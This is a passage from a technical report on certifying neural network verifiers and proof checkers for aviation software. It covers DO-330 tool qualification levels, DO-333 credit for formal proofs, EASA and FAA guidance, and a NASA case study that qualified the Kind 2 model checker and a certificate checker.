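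Pothon (2015) writes in *Dissimilar tools* that the tools cannot share components such as libraries, and that even two tools written in the same language might not count as dissimilar, because they would use the same compiler or interpreter. This would rule out pairing a verifier and a checker that both call Gurobi. A checker written in Python might also not count as dissimilar if the verifier runs on PyTorch, though the developer might address this by showing that the two share no numerical code.

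**Protection.** DO-330 defines protection as a mechanism that keeps one tool function from adversely affecting another. Pothon adds that the developer should show that neither tool can modify the other's output. The developer could run the proof checker as a separate program and give it a copy of the network and property that the verifier cannot modify. Otherwise, the verifier could corrupt the network file, and the checker could accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

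FAQ D.7 warns that showing that two teams worked independently may take more development records than qualification normally requires. Many research groups write both the verifier and its checker, and they may have few such records. A developer in that position would do better to rely on the difference in method between the two tools, or to commission a new checker written from the published proof rules.

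### Do two unqualified tools earn credit?

A developer who runs two dissimilar, unqualified tools and accepts a verdict only when they agree must still apply section 12.2 to decide which tools need qualification and at what level. Section 11.5 of DO-330 lists dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method for tool qualification, but the Forum's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) rejects that description. An alternative method is another way to meet the DO-330 objectives once the developer knows the level. Adding a second tool affects the section 12.2 decision, which comes earlier, so the developer must make that decision again.

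FTP1018 does not give the resulting levels, but Pothon worked them out in 2015. He had raised the topic in the Forum, where members disagreed so much that the group dropped the proposed paper, and he published the analysis as his own view. The table gives his results, where "none" means that the tool needs no qualification.

| Original tool | Level if used alone | Levels with a second tool |
|---|---|---|
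| Criterion 1, software levels A to D | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | Generator: none. Checking tool: TQL-5 |
| Criterion 2, software levels A and B | TQL-4 | Both tools: TQL-5 |
| Criterion 2, software levels C and D | TQL-5 | One tool: TQL-5. The other: none |
| Criterion 3, all software levels | TQL-5 | One tool: TQL-5. The other: none |

Every row contains at least one qualified tool. Pothon's reason is that a developer gets no credit for an unqualified tool if nobody verifies its output, so combining several such tools still earns none ("n x 0 = 0"). A second unqualified tool may well find errors that the first one missed, but the developer cannot claim credit for it.

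Other specialists are less certain. Cofer asks whether either of two model checkers needs qualification if each checks the other's answer, and replies "Probably". Lawford, in work he describes as preliminary, reads DO-330 literally and finds that neither would, because each tool's output has been compared with something. Pothon himself reports that authorities have sometimes made an exception and accepted two unqualified tools for simple, repetitive jobs such as comparing two files, where qualification tests would be unlikely to reveal anything new.

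A neural network verifier is very different from a file-comparison tool, and experience with verifiers supports the stricter view. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned the same false "holds" verdicts because they used the same faulty library. A developer who relied on the literal reading would have treated the matching verdicts as verification.

Two tools can also agree on a wrong result because they received the same faulty input, as Lawford's own example shows. A toolbox for checking tables of requirements passes each table to two separate provers, and Lawford concludes that the provers don't need to be qualified. The toolbox still does, because it prepares the input for both provers, and a fault in its internal copy of the table would affect both in the same way. In neural network verification, the same applies to the program that reads the network and property files if the verifier and the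 checker both depend on it.

### Why the level does not fall

Supporters of certificates often say that certificates make qualification easier. In *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, Mebsout and Tinelli discuss model checkers, which try to prove that a system can never reach a bad state. They argue that a certificate moves the qualification requirements from the complex model checker to a much simpler proof checker. They are right that the proof checker is the tool that needs qualification, but their argument doesn't settle the level at which it must be qualified.

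In the first row of Pothon's table, which covers software level A, the developer qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5 instead of a code generator at TQL-1, and the number of objectives drops from 76 to 14. A different criterion applies to the checking tool because it can only miss an error in the generated code, not insert one into the product.

With a neural network verifier there is no such change. The verifier can only miss an error, by reporting "holds" for a property that is false. The checker can also only miss an error, by accepting a certificate that is invalid. The developer wants the same credit from the checker's answer as from the verifier's verdict, so both tools fall under the same criterion:

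| Credit claimed | Verifier alone | Verifier with checker |
|---|---|---|
| The property only, any software level | Verifier at TQL-5 | Verifier: none. Checker at TQL-5 |
| The property and fewer other activities, levels A and B | Verifier at TQL-4 | Verifier: none. Checker at TQL-4 |
| The property and fewer other activities, levels C and D | Verifier at TQL-5 | Verifier: none. Checker at TQL-5 |

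The second and third rows depend on the authority accepting that the check confirms the activities the developer drops. That acceptance is doubtful under FTP1055.

Adding a second checker to verify the first would leave the second unverified, so a person or a qualified tool has to do the final check.

The aviation criteria make no automatic allowance for the fact that a false "holds" gets through only if the verifier produces a faulty proof and the checker accepts it. One could call this too harsh, but because the verifier earns no credit, the developer has to justify the checker as though any certificate might be faulty. Another DO-330 question, FAQ D.2, leaves room to discuss a lower level with the authority, depending on how significant the credit is and how likely other activities are to catch the same errors. In 2013 Pothon doubted that this FAQ would be easier to apply than the note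 it replaced.

### What a checker gains at TQL-5

At TQL-5 the Forum describes qualification as "a full black box approach". The developer writes down what the tool must do in its intended use (the tool operational requirements), installs the tool, and tests it against them. Nobody needs to see the source code or know how the tool was built. A short, readable checker therefore has to meet the same 14 objectives as a large, obscure program, which removes what looks like the checker's main advantage.

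Tinelli (2015), in *Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools*, puts the major SMT solvers at 100,000 to 250,000 lines of code and the checker for their proofs at about 3,500. SMT solvers decide whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be true. Tinelli considers traditional qualification of these solvers infeasible, but a black-box qualification process does not depend directly on the number of lines. Cofer argues that researchers tend to misjudge how much evidence is needed to qualify a verification tool.

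One SMT solver, Alt-Ergo, has gone through qualification. Airbus wanted to use the solver, which had about 10,000 lines of code, to verify C code for the A350 airliner. According to Tinelli, the work took two to three person-months and about 600 tests, and the team disabled every feature it did not qualify. This is a modest effort for an aircraft programme, but Alt-Ergo was at least ten times smaller than the major solvers, and the team would have to repeat the work for each new version.

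A checker helps most by reducing how often the developer must repeat qualification work. DO-330 lets a developer reuse a previously qualified tool without changes only if the version, the operational requirements and the environment stay the same. If the tool changes, the developer must analyze what to test again. Leading neural network verifiers change every year, but a checker for a fixed set of proof rules could stay the same for much longer. The qualification would still apply to only one project at a time, but the developer could reuse much of the evidence.

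Testing the checker is also easier, because it does not require difficult verification problems with known answers. The developer can create each test with little effort by taking a valid certificate, changing a multiplier or deleting a branch, and working out whether the checker should still accept it. The exact data needed depend on the checker's design.

The developer also avoids some smaller amounts of work. The developer must review a tool's known problems at every qualification level, but a small checker should have fewer of them than a research verifier. TQL-5 does not require a separate tool qualification plan, though the Forum points out that some of the same information must then appear in the project's certification plan. The Forum's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) adds that programs used to test a TQL-5 tool do not need qualification.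 A developer could therefore use a second, unqualified checker to produce the expected answers for thousands of test certificates.

None of these savings removes a qualification objective. A developer who plans to use one version of a verifier on one small network may find it simpler to qualify the verifier at TQL-5 without certificates. Certificates become worthwhile when the verifier changes often, or when the developer wants stronger evidence than black-box tests, which only sample the verifier's behaviour. With certificates, a checker examines the proof behind every verdict the project uses.

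### What a checker gains at TQL-4

The size of the tool matters much more at TQL-4. The developer must write requirements that describe every function of the tool, including those the project does not use, provide more detail about its architecture, and show that the tool meets these requirements. For a mature verifier with many algorithms and options, someone would have to write most of these documents after the verifier was built. A checker with a short list of rules has far fewer functions to describe, and its developer can write the requirements before the code.

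According to Pothon's 2013 guide, the review of interfaces to external components applies only at TQL-1 and TQL-2, and the matching test-coverage analysis only at TQL-1. A verifier that calls Gurobi would therefore not have to meet either objective at TQL-4. The verifier's own undocumented functions would be a bigger obstacle than its use of outside libraries.

FTP1009 adds another requirement at TQL-4. If a program automates part of the checker's own verification and nobody verifies that program's output, the developer must qualify the program at TQL-5. A theorem prover used to prove the checker correct may therefore need qualification too, if the developer wants the proof to replace some of the DO-330 activities.

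Pothon describes several ways to avoid TQL-4 or make it easier to reach. The developer can give up the extra credit and qualify the tool at TQL-5. If a commercial tool's supplier has not provided enough data, DO-330 allows the developer to add what is missing. The developer can also start at TQL-5 and keep records of the tool in service. If some other activity never finds an error after the tool has run, those records can support a later claim to drop that activity.

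Pothon's result for two criterion 2 tools suggests that, at software levels A and B, a developer might qualify the verifier and the checker at TQL-5 each instead of the checker alone at TQL-4. An authority might not accept the comparison, because Pothon had in mind two tools that each perform the whole verification, and a checker cannot produce a result without the verifier's certificate. The developer would also have to requalify the verifier after each update, which certificates are supposed to make unnecessary. Pothon rates the benefits of using two tools as generally very low, and he recommends presenting any such argument to the authority as early as possible.

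### The rule for road vehicles

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, gives more explicit weight to the chance of catching a tool's errors. According to Lawford, the developer first decides whether a tool malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If it could, the developer rates the confidence that some measure will prevent or detect the malfunction and the resulting wrong output. High confidence leads to tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), which requires no qualification methods. Medium confidence leads to TCL2, and lower confidence to TCL3. The scale runs opposite to aviation's, so TCL1 is the least demanding level.

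A neural network verifier could reach TCL1 if the developer had high confidence that the checker would reject faulty proofs. The developer would then have to classify the checker, whose errors could also hide a violation. If nothing detected those errors, the checker would be at TCL3. But ISO 26262 has a middle level, TCL2, which DO-178C lacks. A developer could argue that a wrong acceptance does harm only when the verifier has produced a faulty proof, and that tests of the network would probably expose some of the resulting errors. If an assessor agreed that this amounts to medium confidence, the checker would need only the methods for TCL2.

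## What credit can a formal proof about a neural network earn?

Qualifying a proof checker establishes only that a developer may rely on its answers. To earn certification credit, the developer must also show that a proof about the network meets an objective the authority recognises. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, explains how to do this for conventional airborne software, where proofs can replace many reviews and some tests. A trained network fits the rules for reviews fairly well but fits the rules for tests badly. Aviation bodies are still writing guidance for machine learning.

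### What DO-333 requires of a proof

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. The model describes some part of the software in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and the analysis shows that the model has a given property. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the conditions in 2010, while they were helping to draft the supplement:

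- The notation must be precise and unambiguous.
- The developer must justify the claim that the method is sound.
- The developer must describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, such as limits on the input data or the behaviour of the target computer.
- If someone has translated a requirement from ordinary language, a review or analysis must show that the formal version is conservative. Software that meets the formal version must also meet the original.

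A network easily meets the condition on notation, because weighted sums and ReLU have exact definitions. Equations such as E1 to E3 in the worked example form a precise model. Justifying the assumptions takes more work. For an ACAS Xu network, the developer would have to show that the aircraft's software scales the five measurements the same way as in the proof, and that rounding on the target computer cannot invalidate the result.

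Translating the requirement into a formal statement can be the hardest part. ACAS Xu's Property 3 concerns an intruder that is "directly ahead and moving towards" the aircraft. If the intervals chosen for that phrase are too narrow, the proof does not cover some of the encounters that the phrase describes. A reviewer can compare the five intervals with the sentence, but a requirement that a network recognise a runway in haze is harder to check. There is no agreed set of pixel ranges for "haze", and a limit of 2/255 on each pixel's change would exclude even a modest change in the light. Brown and colleagues warn that when the gap between the informal and formal statements is too large, it may be difficult to show that the formal one is conservative.

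### How a certificate changes the soundness argument

The soundness condition applies to the method, not to the program that implements it. As Cofer explains, developers typically support the claim of soundness with peer-reviewed papers, and DO-333 leaves errors in the program to tool qualification. The auto_LiRPA bug would not have counted against the method, since bound propagation itself is sound and the mistake was in the code. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from a company that sells verification tools, adds that the developer normally documents the justification in the project's certification plan and gives it to the authority early.

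Without certificates, the developer has to justify every technique the verifier may have used to reach its verdict, including its bounding methods, its simplifications and any outside solver. A new version may add techniques that need their own justification. If the verifier produces certificates, the developer can present proof checking as the formal analysis and justify only the checker's rules. For Marabou's tree-shaped certificates, the argument supposes that some input violates the property and follows that input down the tree. The input satisfies the constraints at the root, and at every split it satisfies those of at least one branch. No lemma excludes it, because each lemma holds for every real run of the network. It must therefore satisfy the constraints of some leaf, but the multipliers there show that no input can. This argument doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits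 or found the multipliers. The case-list format of Duong and colleagues gains less because its checker passes each leaf to Gurobi, so the last step depends on Gurobi's method.

Brown and colleagues also distinguish finding a proof from checking it. They write that a proof may be difficult or impossible for a theorem prover to construct, but that checking a finished proof automatically is usually trivial. They do not say that this check could replace a justification of the tool that found the proof. The conditions apply to whatever analysis the developer uses to meet the objective, so they don't seem to rule this out, but an authority would have to agree that checking the proof counts as the analysis.

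### Credit for replacing reviews

DO-178C assumes that developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into a design made up of low-level requirements and an architecture, then into source code, and finally into a compiled program. Reviews and analyses compare each stage with the one before it, and tests run the compiled program.

Brown and colleagues treat a formal proof about any stage before the compiled program as another kind of analysis, with the objectives unchanged. A proof can show that a design complies with its requirements or that a set of requirements contains no conflicts. Proof suits requirements containing "always" or "never", which no finite set of tests can fully verify.

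In the NASA report *DO-333 case studies*, for example, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal method to a two-channel flight guidance system. The model-checking study covered the logic that selects the guidance mode, which the team had modelled in Simulink and Stateflow. A model checker examined whether this design was accurate, consistent and compliant with the high-level requirements, one of which was that the vertical approach mode is active only when the lateral approach mode is also active. These objectives apply to the design, so meeting them would not remove the need to test the compiled program. Cofer and Miller present the studies as illustrations of the evidence, not as a complete certification effort.

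### Credit for replacing tests

A test runs the compiled program that will fly, including any mistakes the compiler made, while a proof usually concerns the source code or a model of it. To use such a proof in place of tests, the developer must also show that the compiled program keeps the proved property, which Brown and colleagues call property preservation.

Replacing tests with proofs also requires a substitute for structural coverage, which measures how thorough the tests are by recording which parts of the code they ran. A part that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. A proof does not run any code, so DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four other activities. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes these activities and Airbus's experience with them.

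Airbus used proof instead of some tests on the A400M, A380 and A350 aircraft. For each C function, an engineer writes a contract that states the conditions on the function's inputs and the required result. After the code is produced, Airbus uses a proof tool to try to prove that it meets the contract. Airbus also analyses the compiler's output to confirm that it preserves the properties proved. The method replaced tests of individual functions, but Airbus still tests how the parts work together because its high-level requirements are informal. Even with the extra work, the method took less effort overall than unit testing, partly because it made maintenance easier. Airbus began this work under DO-178B, which had no rules for it, so it needed the authorities' agreement to use proof as an alternative method.

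The table compares Airbus's C functions with a trained network. The last column shows the same four activities for the kind of network and property that current verifiers handle.

| Activity that replaces structural coverage | Airbus's C functions | A trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Verify each requirement completely and justify the assumptions | The tool proves each property for all inputs, and engineers verify the assumptions | A checked certificate can do this for each property, given justified assumptions |
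| Show that the requirements specify an output for every input | The tool and a manual review confirm that the contract covers every case | A few properties restrict the output in some regions and leave it open elsewhere |
| Show that outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Engineers compare the data flows in the code with the design | In a fully connected network, nearly every output depends on every input |
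| Find code that no requirement explains | A manual review looks for unreachable code | No single weight corresponds to a requirement |

The second row causes the most trouble. In the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer who cannot show that the requirements are complete must fall back on structural coverage. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The fallback would then be easy to satisfy and would reveal almost nothing about the network.

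An exception may be possible for a network that imitates an existing algorithm. Collins Aerospace built such a network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. The algorithm gives an answer for every input, so a developer could in principle require the network's output to always stay within a set distance of the algorithm's. The verifier would then need a formal model of the algorithm as well as the network.

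According to AdaCore, the published supplement lets formal analysis meet every objective for the compiled program except those of the tests that show it is compatible with its hardware. Brown and colleagues had expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main source of evidence. For most networks, though, the missing requirements are a bigger obstacle than the rule, whether as published or as Brown and colleagues expected it. A developer has a much better case for using a certificate in addition to the tests than in place of them. Using it this way also keeps the checker under tool criterion 3.

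### Which objective a proof about a network would meet

The closest DO-178C objective is the one from the NASA study, that the design complies with the high-level requirements. The property would serve as a high-level requirement and the trained weights as the design. The certificate need not cover more than one property, since Brown and colleagues allow a developer to formalise some requirements and verify the rest in the usual way.

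However, DO-178C also requires traceability, meaning the developer must be able to link each part of the design to a requirement it serves. Engineers write low-level requirements with this in mind, but training produces weights that nobody can interpret one by one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, lists this among the gaps in the current approach. A proof can show that the weights together satisfy a property without showing what any individual weight is for.

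The draft standard deals with the gap by adding a layer between the system and its software. This layer, called the machine learning constituent, contains the trained model and the processing of its data. The developer verifies the trained model against its requirements in this layer, then implements it under an unchanged DO-178C. A certificate for a "holds" verdict would fit most naturally into this verification. The developer would still have to show that the implemented model performs like the trained one, a step that resembles property preservation in DO-333. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can assess this only after integrating the model into the wider software or system.

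A certificate would help with only some of the objectives in EASA's guidance. It could support the claim that small disturbances to the input do not change the result, but it could not show that the training data are complete or that the network performs well on new data from normal operation. EASA also expects a numerical limit on how far performance may fall on new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers typically support this limit with extensive tests and theoretical analysis, which may include robustness guarantees. A certificate could help justify the limit but could not establish it alone, because it does not show how often each kind of input occurs.

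How much credit a proof can earn depends on the property it proves. A single ACAS Xu property covers a range of encounters, so its proof may satisfy a complete requirement. An image-robustness proof covers only small changes to one photograph. Two hundred such proofs are much stronger evidence than two hundred ordinary tests, but they still cover only a sample of what a camera could see.

Collins Aerospace (2023) compares the study of a network near the edge of its intended operating conditions with the abnormal-input tests in DO-178C. Dassault-Aviation has tried formal methods on abnormal inputs in conventional flight-control software for its Falcon jets. The software had a few hundred conditions that had to hold for both normal and abnormal inputs. Engineers had justified these by hand because designing tests for them had proved costly and inconclusive. Moy and Ledinot report that one analysis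 tool proved about 85% of the conditions automatically, and theorem provers handled the rest. The proofs strengthened the manual justification but did not replace any tests. A network developer could claim the same kind of credit without having to solve the coverage problem.

### EASA's guidance and rulemaking

EASA has published guidance on machine learning but no final rules. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It lists objectives that EASA expects to apply, but EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The paper can be used in a project through a Certification Review Item, a document EASA uses to settle a particular issue with an applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained before deployment on labelled examples, and none at software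 levels A or B. They also list formal methods for neural networks among the techniques "being explored as acceptable means of compliance".

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff on the ground. According to EASA's summary, formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with its intended behaviour, and so support several of the concept paper's objectives. EASA also says that further work is needed on the scale and applicability of the tools. The report deliberately recommends no particular method or tool. MLEAP, a research project that EASA launched in May 2022, took up the results. EASA lists ACAS Xu collision avoidance for drones as one of MLEAP's three use cases.

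The formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also opened a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a person present.

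### The draft industry standard

A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing the standard under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. EASA and the FAA both take part. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target publication date of 31 December 2026. Three supporting reports, including one with worked use cases, are due in mid-2027.

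The first issue will cover only networks that do not learn in service, and only up to software level C. The level C limit weakens the short-term case for proof checkers. A small checker saves the most work at TQL-4, which verification tools need only at levels A and B, and the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for machine learning at those levels.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 but has not set detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to use existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient, start with low-risk uses, and approve fixed networks before ones that continue to learn. DO-178C and its supplements therefore remain the starting point, and a developer could propose a checked proof for a particular project.

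The FAA handles such proposals through an Issue Paper, which records how the applicant will show compliance. Collins Aerospace obtained one for its cruising-altitude network. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins offered test results in its white paper as evidence that the network met its requirements, and they mention no formal proof.

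In later meetings with industry, the FAA described characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements. One is sensitivity, the change in output when the input changes slightly, and a certificate can prove a limit on it within a stated region. Another is behaviour outside the intended operating conditions, which a verifier can also examine if the developer extends the input region. Expected error and level of confidence are statistical, so they need other evidence. The FAA has also criticised the draft ED-324 for concentrating on the development process instead of the finished network, which supports the use of certificates because they are evidence about the network itself.

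### Certificates and checkers in these documents

EASA's summary of ForMuLA, the committee's presentation of ED-324, and Bezzecchi and colleagues' comparison of the two regulators do not mention proof certificates or proof checkers. Nor does any heading in EASA's concept paper. These omissions give a developer no evidence that a regulator has accepted or rejected the approach.

The nearest statement is about AI-based tools in general. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is close to the test in section 12.2 of DO-178C. EASA's statement would apply most directly to an AI system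 that writes proofs, since a conventional verifier is not AI-based even when it analyses a network. EASA does not explain what counts as full and independent verification, or whether a program can perform it.

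## What happened when a model checker's certificates were tried against DO-330?

In a study for NASA, engineers at Rockwell Collins and researchers at the University of Iowa prepared a DO-330 qualification package for Kind 2, a model checker. They then prepared another for a proof checker that would verify Kind 2's certificates, leaving Kind 2 itself unqualified. They found nothing that would prevent either approach, and they estimated that the proof checker took about three quarters as much effort as Kind 2. Even so, they expected most avionics developers to prefer qualifying the model checker.

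### A simulated qualification

NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned the study, with encouragement from the FAA, because formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, led the work from 2014 to 2016 with the university as its subcontractor. The Iowa researchers, Mebsout and Tinelli, had helped develop Kind 2. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) gives the full results, including a survey of obstacles to qualifying existing tools.

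Rockwell Collins's own certification experts reviewed the Kind 2 package and judged that it met DO-330. NASA describes the exercise as a "simulated qualification". It was not part of an aircraft project and did not lead to approval by the FAA or any other authority.

NASA also funded a parallel study led by Kestrel Technology, with Honeywell among the subcontractors. That team simulated the qualification of another model checker, Java PathFinder, and of CodeHawk, an engine for tools that analyse program code, but only the Rockwell Collins study tried certificates.

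A model checker tries to prove that a system never reaches a state that violates a property. Kind 2 is a model checker for systems that repeatedly read inputs, update their memory and produce outputs. The user describes the system in a language called Lustre and adds the properties. For each property, Kind 2 returns either a confirmation or a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation. An ordinary confirmation, like a neural network verifier's "holds", comes with no evidence.

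In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (2017), Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues used the flight guidance logic from Cofer and Miller's earlier NASA report as their test case. A Rockwell Collins tool translated the design from Stateflow into Lustre, and engineers translated the written requirements by hand. The case study did not include the Stateflow translator. A real project would have to justify that step separately, whether it qualified the model checker or the certificate checker.

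### An inductive invariant as the certificate

The system can run for any number of steps, so a proof cannot list them all. Kind 2 instead looks for an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

Take a program with two numbers. At the start $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, and each step adds $y$ to $x$ and leaves $y$ unchanged. The property $P$ is that $x \ge 0$. It is always true, but $P$ alone is too weak for an inductive proof. The state $x = 0$, $y = -5$ satisfies $P$, and the next step gives $x = -5$. The program never reaches that state, but $P$ does not exclude it. The stronger statement $\varphi$, that $x \ge 0$ and $y \ge 1$, solves the problem. A checker has to confirm three things:

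- $\varphi$ holds at the start, since $0 \ge 0$ and $1 \ge 1$.
- If $\varphi$ holds before a step, it holds afterwards, since adding a positive number to $x$ keeps it non-negative.
- $\varphi$ implies $P$.

In general, the certificate is a pair $(k, \varphi)$, where $k$ is how many consecutive steps the proof may look back over. In this example, $k$ is 1. For a larger $k$, the checker confirms that $\varphi$ holds in the first $k$ states and that any $k$ consecutive states satisfying $\varphi$ are always followed by another that satisfies it.

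Kind 2 runs several proof methods at once, and whichever one succeeds produces a certificate of this form. Kind 2 combines two certificates by joining their statements with "and" and keeping the larger $k$.

The pairs can take a long time to check, because the work grows roughly with the square of $k$. In early tests that Tinelli presented in 2015, Kind 2 proved one property in 56 minutes, but the solver Z3 then took almost three hours to check the certificate, which had $k = 52$.

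Kind 2 therefore first simplifies each certificate by looking for a smaller $k$ and removing parts of $\varphi$ that the proof does not need. Mebsout and Tinelli report that this shortened the invariant in 42% of their benchmarks, by 74% on average. In one case it removed 236 of 243 parts. It lowered $k$ in 11% of the benchmarks, once from 36 to 2. Even with the extra work of simplifying, more certificates passed within the time limit.

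### From the invariant to a checked proof

An SMT solver can confirm the three conditions, but the developer would then have to trust the solver. The Iowa team used CVC4, a solver that can produce proofs of its answers. Kind 2 combines CVC4's proofs of the three conditions into one proof that the property always holds.

The LFSC (Logical Framework with Side Conditions) checker reads the result. It takes its rules from separate files (signatures) instead of having them built in. One rule, for example, derives $t_1 = t_3$ from $t_1 = t_2$ and $t_2 = t_3$. The Iowa team added a signature with the rules for induction to those that CVC4 already used.

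A side condition is a small program attached to a rule. The checker runs it to compute part of a step, so the proof can omit that part. This makes proofs shorter and faster to check but adds code to the trusted base. In the induction rule, side conditions build the formulas that CVC4 must have proved. A mistake in one of them could make the checker accept a proof of the wrong formula.

CVC4's proofs are detailed enough for the checker to replay one step at a time. Wagner and colleagues contrast them with other solvers' proofs, which leave out steps the checker has to reconstruct.

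### Checking the translation with two front ends

The proof concerns Kind 2's internal version of the system, not the Lustre file. Kind 2's front end reads the file and simplifies the system while translating it, so a fault there could produce a valid proof about a system other than the one in the file.

The team used a second translator to detect such faults. It came from JKind, another Lustre model checker, which Rockwell Collins developed independently in a different programming language. Kind 2 takes both translations of the same file and builds a combined system, called an observer, that feeds them identical inputs. Kind 2 then tries to prove that the property always has the same truth value in both. This proof has its own certificate, which the LFSC checker verifies like the first one. Two tools used for railway software had already compared translations in this way.

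Mebsout and Tinelli illustrate the method with a component that has inputs $a$ and $b$ and an output $c$. The output starts at 1 and then becomes the larger of its previous value and $a + b$. The property is that $c$ is positive whenever both inputs are. JKind describes the first step and all later steps with one formula and a switch, while Kind 2 uses two separate formulas. The observer sets $a_1 = a_2$ and $b_1 = b_2$, where the subscripts mark the two translations. Kind 2 then tries to prove that the two versions of the property always agree. It also tries to prove helpful facts such as $c_1 = c_2$, but it does not require them.

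The comparison allows harmless differences between the translations, since only the property's truth value has to match. It cannot detect an error in interpreting Lustre that both tools share. Wagner and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the tools have no such shared defect, because separate teams wrote them in different languages. This argument addresses common-cause errors but does not prove that either translation is correct.

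### How often the chain worked

Mebsout and Tinelli tested the chain on academic models and a smaller set of industrial-grade ones, including railway and aerospace controllers. They kept only problems that Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. For about 80% of these, they could produce and check a proof that the property always holds. With the translation proof included, the figure fell to 60%.

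Most failures came from gaps in CVC4's ability to write proofs. The slowest stages were proving that the translations agreed and simplifying the certificates. The full chain took less than ten times as long as proving the property alone. That may be acceptable for a proof that takes seconds, but developers would notice it on one that takes hours.

The trusted base had three parts:

- the LFSC checker, with 5,300 lines of C++;
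- the rule files, with 444 lines;
- the assumption that Kind 2 and JKind did not share a defect that the comparison would miss.

The rules included `trust_f`, which derives any formula. CVC4 could use it to fill the gap when it could not prove a step, so a proof that uses this rule can pass the checker without establishing its conclusion. Mebsout and Tinelli described the rule as temporary and did not report how many of the checked proofs used it, so the 80% and 60% figures are upper limits on the share of complete proofs.

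### The two qualification packages

The team placed both tools under criterion 3, and therefore at TQL-5. The developer would use Kind 2 to meet the same design objectives as in Cofer and Miller's study, and would not use the result to drop any other activity. The proof checker, Check-It, would support the same claims. The team's study therefore gives no direct evidence about the effort of qualifying a tool at TQL-4.

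| | Qualifying Kind 2 | Qualifying Check-It |
|---|---|---|
| Level | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Tool operational requirements | 111 | 82 |
| Main subjects of the requirements or tests | Lustre features, rejection of bad input, correct answers on true and false properties | Missing or invalid certificates, compatibility with Kind 2, speed, acceptance of proof rules |
| Solver used | Z3 | CVC4, unqualified |
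| Estimated effort | 100% | About 75% |

For Kind 2, the team tested a limited part of the Lustre language and bounded the input length. The tests exposed some errors, which the developers corrected or planned to correct. DO-330 allows a qualified tool to have known errors if the developer identifies their impact and any limits they place on the tool's use. Wagner and colleagues found no barrier to qualifying Kind 2, though a real applicant would have to add details of its own configuration management and quality assurance.

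Check-It's requirements were simpler to write and verify. The team reviewed the proof rules by hand and added tests based on the results, including some to check that Check-It didn't accept unsound rules. In a real project, the developer would have to make sure Check-It rejected `trust_f`. Proofs that depended on it would then fail, and some of Kind 2's confirmations would earn no credit.

The package also covered the four concerns in DO-330's FAQ D.7. The team relied on the two tools' different methods to avoid common-cause errors. They also concluded that Check-It would expose the problem if Kind 2 failed to write one of its two certificates or wrote a faulty one.

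### Why the saving was small

In 2016, Mebsout and Tinelli described certificates as "an innovative way to reduce the cost of tool qualification", but in the 2017 paper they and their co-authors concluded that the checker was "not dramatically easier or less costly" to qualify. This finding carries some weight because it comes partly from the people who built the certificates. However, the 75% figure is their estimate from a single case, and they do not specify whether it includes the work of making Kind 2 and CVC4 produce proofs.

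The structure of TQL-5 explains part of the result. Only six of its 14 objectives concern how the tool operates, and a simpler tool saves the most work on those six. The other eight cover configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority.

Wagner and colleagues also found the checker approach harder to explain to certification experts than direct qualification, and they considered it riskier for that reason. An applicant qualifying Kind 2 directly has to describe one tool and its tests, while an applicant using Check-It has to explain induction, two certificates, a comparison between two translators and why none of the tools that produced the evidence needs qualification.

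Wagner and colleagues expected most developers to choose TQL-5 qualification of the model checker if they considered only cost and perceived risk. They recommended the proof checker because it gives greater assurance and suits developers who want to keep improving their tools. Kind 2 could change without affecting the qualified checker as long as the proof format stayed the same, and other model checkers could use that format too.

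Suppose that requalifying Kind 2 after an update takes a fifth of the original effort. After five updates, the direct route has taken twice the original effort, while the Check-It route has still taken only three quarters of it if the format has not changed. A developer who never updates Kind 2 saves only the initial quarter, and discussions with the authority may use up that saving.

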